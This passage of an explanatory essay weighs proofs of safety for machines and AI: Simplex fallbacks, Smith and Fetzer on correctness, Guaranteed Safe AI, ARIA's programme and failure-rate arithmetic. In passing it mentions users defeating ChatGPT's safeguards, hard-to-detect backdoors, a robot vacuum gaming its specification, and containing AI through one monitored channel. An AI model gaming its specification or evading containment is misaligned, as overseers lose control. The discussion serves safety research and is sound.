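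With this architecture, the fallback can be a complicated controller that nobody has verified. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. However, the check relies on a model of the plant, so if the model overestimates the brakes, the check can approve a stopping plan that the real brakes can't carry out.

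Some machines have no safe state to stop in. An aeroplane can't stop in flight. A car usually can stop, but it is hardly safe stationary in a motorway lane. An artificial pancreas can't simply switch off, because both too little and too much insulin are dangerous. The definition of R allows for this because it requires the fallback only to keep the system in safe states, not to bring it to rest. For example, an aeroplane could circle at a safe height, but circling uses fuel, so a proof that covers the rest of the flight must include a landing.

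Frequent interventions can remove the benefit of the learned controller. In the original Simplex, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a single bad command ends the network's use. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead returns control when the system is safe and stable again.

If control returns to the network too readily, the car may lurch between hard braking and acceleration. Designers can therefore set a stricter condition for switching back than for intervening. A car following another at 30 m/s might brake when the gap falls below 55 metres but return control only above 65 metres. Phan and colleagues' retraining reduces the need for interventions by making the network give fewer unsafe commands. A shield can also preserve more of the network's choices than a fixed fallback. In Prebet and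 colleagues' highway tests, the shielded network matched the best average reward in ordinary traffic and behind a braking car, without any crashes.

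## Whether a closed system can be proven safe

A monitor can check some of a proof's assumptions while a machine runs, but it depends on sensors, brakes and a model of its own. However engineers divide the work between monitors and advance proofs, the claim that a real machine is safe rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The model includes every influence that bears on safety.
2. The safety property rules out the harm that matters.
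3. The machine behaves as the model describes.
4. The proof is sound, so nothing the model allows violates the property.

If all four are true, the machine is safe.

Only the fourth premise is mathematical. The proof for the heated room takes one line of algebra, but the algebra can't show whether somebody will leave a window open. People can support the first and third premises only by observing and measuring the world. The second depends on facts about what causes harm and on what people care about.

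The first premise is another way of stating that the system is closed. So a proof can show that a system is safe if it is closed and behaves as modelled, but not that a real system is closed.

An engineer could try to make the first premise true automatically by using a model in which the environment can do anything. No car controller is safe in such a model, because it includes cases like a lorry falling from a bridge onto the bonnet. The approach works better for some software. A proof that a program never writes outside its own block of memory can cover every possible input, but it still assumes that the memory chip stores what the processor sends it.

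Engineers can also replace part of the third premise with another proof, as later work on seL4 did for the compiler. The result still depends on the processor matching its description. A manufacturer could verify the circuit design against that description, but would then rely on the factory having built the circuit as designed. Each step can replace an assumption with a more reliable one, but an assumption about a physical object always remains.

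### Smith and Fetzer

*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper Brian Cantwell Smith wrote for a conference on unintentional nuclear war, gives the example of an American early-warning radar in Greenland that mistook the rising moon for a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960. A computer could satisfy its specification perfectly and still make this mistake if the people who wrote the specification forgot about the moon.

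A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and both are formal objects. The specification depends on a model of the world, and Smith argued that there is no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. He thought "relative consistency" would be a more accurate name than "correctness" for what such proofs establish.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can verify a running program absolutely, only on the condition that the machine works as described. We can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a physical machine causes physical events, and any prediction of those events depends on how the hardware behaves.

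Ten computer scientists attacked the article in a joint letter. They complained that Fetzer had distorted the aims of verification and blamed the journal's editors for publishing it. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). They accepted that specialists knew the limits of their proofs, but thought the public had been given a different impression.

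This impression soon mattered in a dispute over the Viper microprocessor. The British Ministry of Defence had developed Viper for safety-critical uses. The chip's promoters advertised it as proven correct, but the machine-checked proof did not extend down to individual logic gates. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the design, sued the ministry for misrepresentation in 1991 but went into liquidation before a court could rule.

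Fetzer's distinction seems right, but it applies to all applied mathematics. A calculation that a bridge can carry a load also assumes that the steel has its rated strength, and such calculations are still useful. The practical questions are how well the evidence supports the assumptions and whether the people who rely on the proof know what those assumptions are.

### The case for strong guarantees

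*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. The proofs would cover hardware as well as software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this plan as a hierarchy that starts with simple devices, such as sensors, memory chips and processors. Each device would have a protocol that reveals any failure or tampering, and a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. Engineers would then combine these devices into larger systems and build the proofs for those systems from the proofs for the devices.

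Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which covers a wider family of methods. A guaranteed safe AI system has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

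These correspond roughly to E, Φ and the verification tool in Seshia and colleagues' scheme. Seshia also co-authored this paper, although he has written that a proof of unconditional safety is probably not achievable. The definition is compatible with that view because it doesn't require an unconditional proof. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation occurs in the model, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation.

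The world model does not have to be exact either, and can be a set of models or a probability distribution over them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one, which is how the crosswind theorem treats gusts. However, the definition also requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. This is the first premise of the argument above. The verifier only compares the system with the model, so it can't check this premise.

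The main argument for proving safety is that testing can miss failures that an adversary will find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer can also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the input that triggers it. A proof that a safety property holds for every input would rule out both kinds of failure for that property.

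They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Materials and inspections improved over the same period, so theory was only part of the cause. But the comparison shows that an approximate model can make a real structure much safer.

Another advantage is that people who don't trust each other can all check the same proof. Finding a proof may be extremely difficult, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. A regulator could therefore accept a design from a company or AI system it doesn't trust, as long as the regulator agrees with the specification and the model.

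### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

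The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. Ammann, the programme's new director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

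According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. The first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will still run to completion. A new call for proposals closed on 1 July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 to £3.5 million for each team that builds and verifies security-critical components, and £2 to £3 million for a team that attacks them.

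ARIA attributes the change to the urgency of cyber defence, not to any failure of the cyber-physical work. Still, software is an easier place to start, because its interface with its surroundings is often well defined. As the tools mature, Ammann hopes to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices. The programme ends in late 2027, and she leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

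### Influences missing from the model

Critics of these plans mostly accept that proofs can be sound. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather engineers spend that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

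A safety proof can leave out an influence that later causes a failure. In 2024, a container ship lost power and hit a pier of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and six people died. If engineers had proved in 1977 that the bridge could carry its traffic in any expected wind, the proof would still have been valid, because it didn't cover ship collisions. Engineers could have covered them without predicting the ship's electrical fault, by assuming that any ship using the channel might hit a pier at full speed and designing for that. But ships have grown much larger since 1977, so somebody would have had to keep that assumption up to date.

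Biology is harder because even the worst case is difficult to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. This requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Knowing more physics wouldn't be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on the state of the cells it meets. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and propose inferring the cells' state from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

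Defenders of provable safety reply that they are making a weaker claim than the one these objections address. The same paper also proposes DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could meet this requirement by refusing every sequence that a regulator hasn't digitally signed. The proof would be about signatures and electronics, and wouldn't require simulating a human body. The reply works for this machine, although the regulator still has to decide which sequences to sign. But the objections apply to the paper's proposal to verify arbitrary sequences.

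Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the worry that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for uncertainty that somebody thought to include. For example, a model of a missile-warning system can assign wide error bounds to every missile track and still omit the moon, whose radar echoes can be mistaken for missiles.

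Proponents of safety proofs also argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. But a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, whereas a plan has to work only once and the planner can correct it along the way. Engineers also need the model before they deploy the AI system, and they may not be able to extract one from it.

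Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to the objection that the assumptions make proofs pointless. It doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because a list of threats also makes assumptions explicit, probably with less work.

The list can't show whether its assumptions are sufficient. In the braking example, the attempt to prove the 25-metre rule safe fails, which shows that the engineer forgot to account for the time between decisions. Engineers can therefore learn from an attempted proof even if they never fully trust the model.

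### Specifying harm

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let O be whether an action is truly harmful, and let I be the specification's verdict. The mutual information between them is

$$
I(O;I) = H(O) - H(O\mid I),
$$

where H(O) is the uncertainty about harm before we know the verdict, and H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Young concludes that for an ambiguous concept such as harm, the mutual information is always less than H(O), however much data the designers use.

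The mutual information is less than H(O) exactly when some uncertainty remains, so this conclusion depends on the premise that the verdict never fully determines whether an action is harmful. Young defends the premise by pointing out that harm is external to the specification and depends on context. The premise is plausible for harm in general, but the mathematics doesn't prove it.

Even if the premise is true, an incomplete specification can still prevent every harm. Suppose 10% of the actions available to a machine are harmful, and the specification forbids 20%, including all the harmful ones. The uncertainty about whether an action is harmful is initially 0.469 bits. Knowing that an action is permitted removes all of it, but a forbidden action has an even chance of being harmful, so an average of 0.2 bits remains. The specification captures only 57% of the information about harm, yet a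 machine that follows it does no harm, though it also avoids some harmless actions.

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest specifications that are sufficient for safety without being necessary. These are fairly easy to write for many dynamical systems. For example, requiring a car to stay at least a metre from everything else forbids many harmless manoeuvres, but it rules out collisions without a definition of harm. For a chatbot that gives advice, however, nobody knows a useful rule that is certain to forbid every harmful answer. A specification can also fail because a capable system may find ways to satisfy it that its designers did not foresee, such as a robot vacuum cleaner dumping dirt so that it can clean it up again.

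Young proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, enforced by hardware that works regardless of what the software does. A circuit breaker works this way because it responds only to the current. The proposal has something in common with Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, since "the arm never pushes with more than 50 newtons" is a precise property that engineers can try to prove. They still have to decide whether 50 newtons is low enough for the people nearby.

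### Matching the proof to the machine

A buyer who receives a machine with a proof may be unable to tell whether the proof describes that machine. The factory may have substituted a cheaper chip, or somebody may have added a backdoor. A customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect it at all. The proof is easy to check, but confirming that the machine matches it may require access to the full design and repeated physical inspections, which companies have reasons to refuse.

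Ammann lists this as one of the programme's open problems and mentions cryptographic methods and supply-chain security as partial solutions. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. If a machine could no longer produce a valid signature, users would know that somebody had opened it. The plan also assumes that the detector is reliable, which is another physical assumption, but manufacturers can test it by attacking samples.

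Attackers have already exploited the difference between a proof's model and the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some formally verified systems have been hacked through the physical properties of their components. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents until a program overwrites them does not cover such an attack.

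According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew, in an American military research programme. This shows that a proof with empirical premises can give useful protection against skilled attackers, although it doesn't prove that the hardware matched the model in every respect.

### Finding the proof

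The fourth premise is mathematical but still not easy to establish. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification tools. This is hard to dispute, since the networks in the 2026 competition had at most a thousand units. He also argues that conclusions based on treating floating-point numbers as real numbers will be irrelevant. That is too strong for ordinary networks, because Murray's margins can cover rounding errors when a property holds clearly enough.

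Advocates answer that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify an arbitrary one. This is also the practical answer to undecidability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one option, using AI to write ordinary code that does the network's job, then verifying the code. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but doubts that such code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. In a car, those tasks probably include recognising pedestrians in camera images. Planning and braking are more promising candidates for verified code. Engineers can also keep the network and add a verified monitor.

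AI may also make proofs much easier to find. Ammann expects large numbers of AI agents to produce them, with a small trusted program checking the results. She adds that trust then depends mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to review carefully. This is very close to Hatfield-Dodds's objection. The two disagree mainly about whether making proofs easier to find is worth a large investment when the rest of the argument remains difficult.

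### The arithmetic of conditional guarantees

Suppose the proof for a car relies on five assumptions, about its brakes, its computer, its perception, the road and other drivers. Each assumption fails in at most 0.1% of missions. The proof covers every mission in which all five hold, so

$$
\Pr(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one assumption fails}) \;\le\; 5 \times 0.1\% = 0.5\% .
$$

The 0.5% bound holds however the failures are related. It would be 0.499% if they were independent and 0.1% if they always happened together. Better mathematics would hardly lower the bound. If a possible bug in the verifier added another 0.01%, removing that bug would lower the total only from 0.51% to 0.5%.

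The true rate of harm may be much lower, because a false assumption often has no consequences. A slippery road matters only if the car has to brake hard. If 1% of missions with a false assumption ended in a crash, the bound would fall to 0.005%. But the engineer needs evidence for that 1% from outside the safety proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation over time. They infer that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this formula to hold, ε has to bound the probability of an error at a step given that none has happened before. If ε bounds only the overall probability of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety is 1 − nε. A car that makes ten decisions per second goes through 36,000 steps in an hour. Even with ε at 0.001%,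 the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is only 70% under the first formula and 64% under the second.

### Failure rates that testing cannot show

Aviation has much stricter targets. Regulators in the United States and Europe require any failure condition that could cause a crash with many deaths to have an average probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They based this figure on historical accident rates. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed about a hundred such failure conditions per aircraft, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each.

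A bound of 0.5% for a two-hour flight is 0.25% per hour, which is 2.5 million times the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If there are five assumptions, each can have a failure probability of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour on average to meet that target, unless the engineers can show that most failures are harmless.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system with that rate fails on average once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the test would last 34 years.

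Redundancy doesn't remove the need for a long test, because two programs may not fail independently. If each fails once in 30,000 hours, a rate engineers can measure, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both programs, such as a mistake in their shared specification, the probability of a joint failure is about 30 times higher. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can rule out such shared causes without measuring the joint failure rate, which takes as long as the original test. Aviation regulators therefore don't ask for a measured failure rate for software. They require a development process that becomes stricter as the possible consequences of failure get worse.

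A proof can avoid this problem for the controller, since it covers every state in the model without any test hours. But the assumptions also need evidence, which raises the same problem. At modest crash rates, direct testing may even give a tighter bound than the proof. If 4,603 representative missions pass without a crash, an engineer can conclude with 99% confidence that the crash rate is at most 0.1%, below the 0.5% from the five assumptions.

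The proof's advantage is that evidence for its assumptions can come from other systems. A newly trained network has no driving record, but its car may use the same brakes as a million others. If each of those cars drives 300 hours a year, the fleet accumulates three billion hours in ten years. If the brakes always achieve the assumed deceleration on dry roads during that time, this record supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the brakes. The record remains useful after engineers retrain the network, as long as the new network uses the brakes similarly. Few assumptions have such a record, and assumptions about how people will behave around a new kind of machine can't have one yet.

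### Frontier AI systems

The most capable general-purpose AI systems are even harder to prove safe. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Tegmark and Russell helped to plan the document, and Dalrymple contributed to it, so sceptics are not the only people who hold its view of formal verification.

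The document says formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It also says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work may help. The 2026 results described here don't change that assessment, because the verified networks are many thousands of times smaller than frontier systems.

Song and colleagues see more immediate uses for proofs in the software around an AI system. Engineers could verify code that the system writes, or the measures that contain it. For example, they could prove that a program can send messages only through one monitored channel, without a theory of what the AI system will try to send. For that proof to help contain the system, the hardware must offer no other channel, and whoever monitors the messages must be able to recognise a dangerous one.
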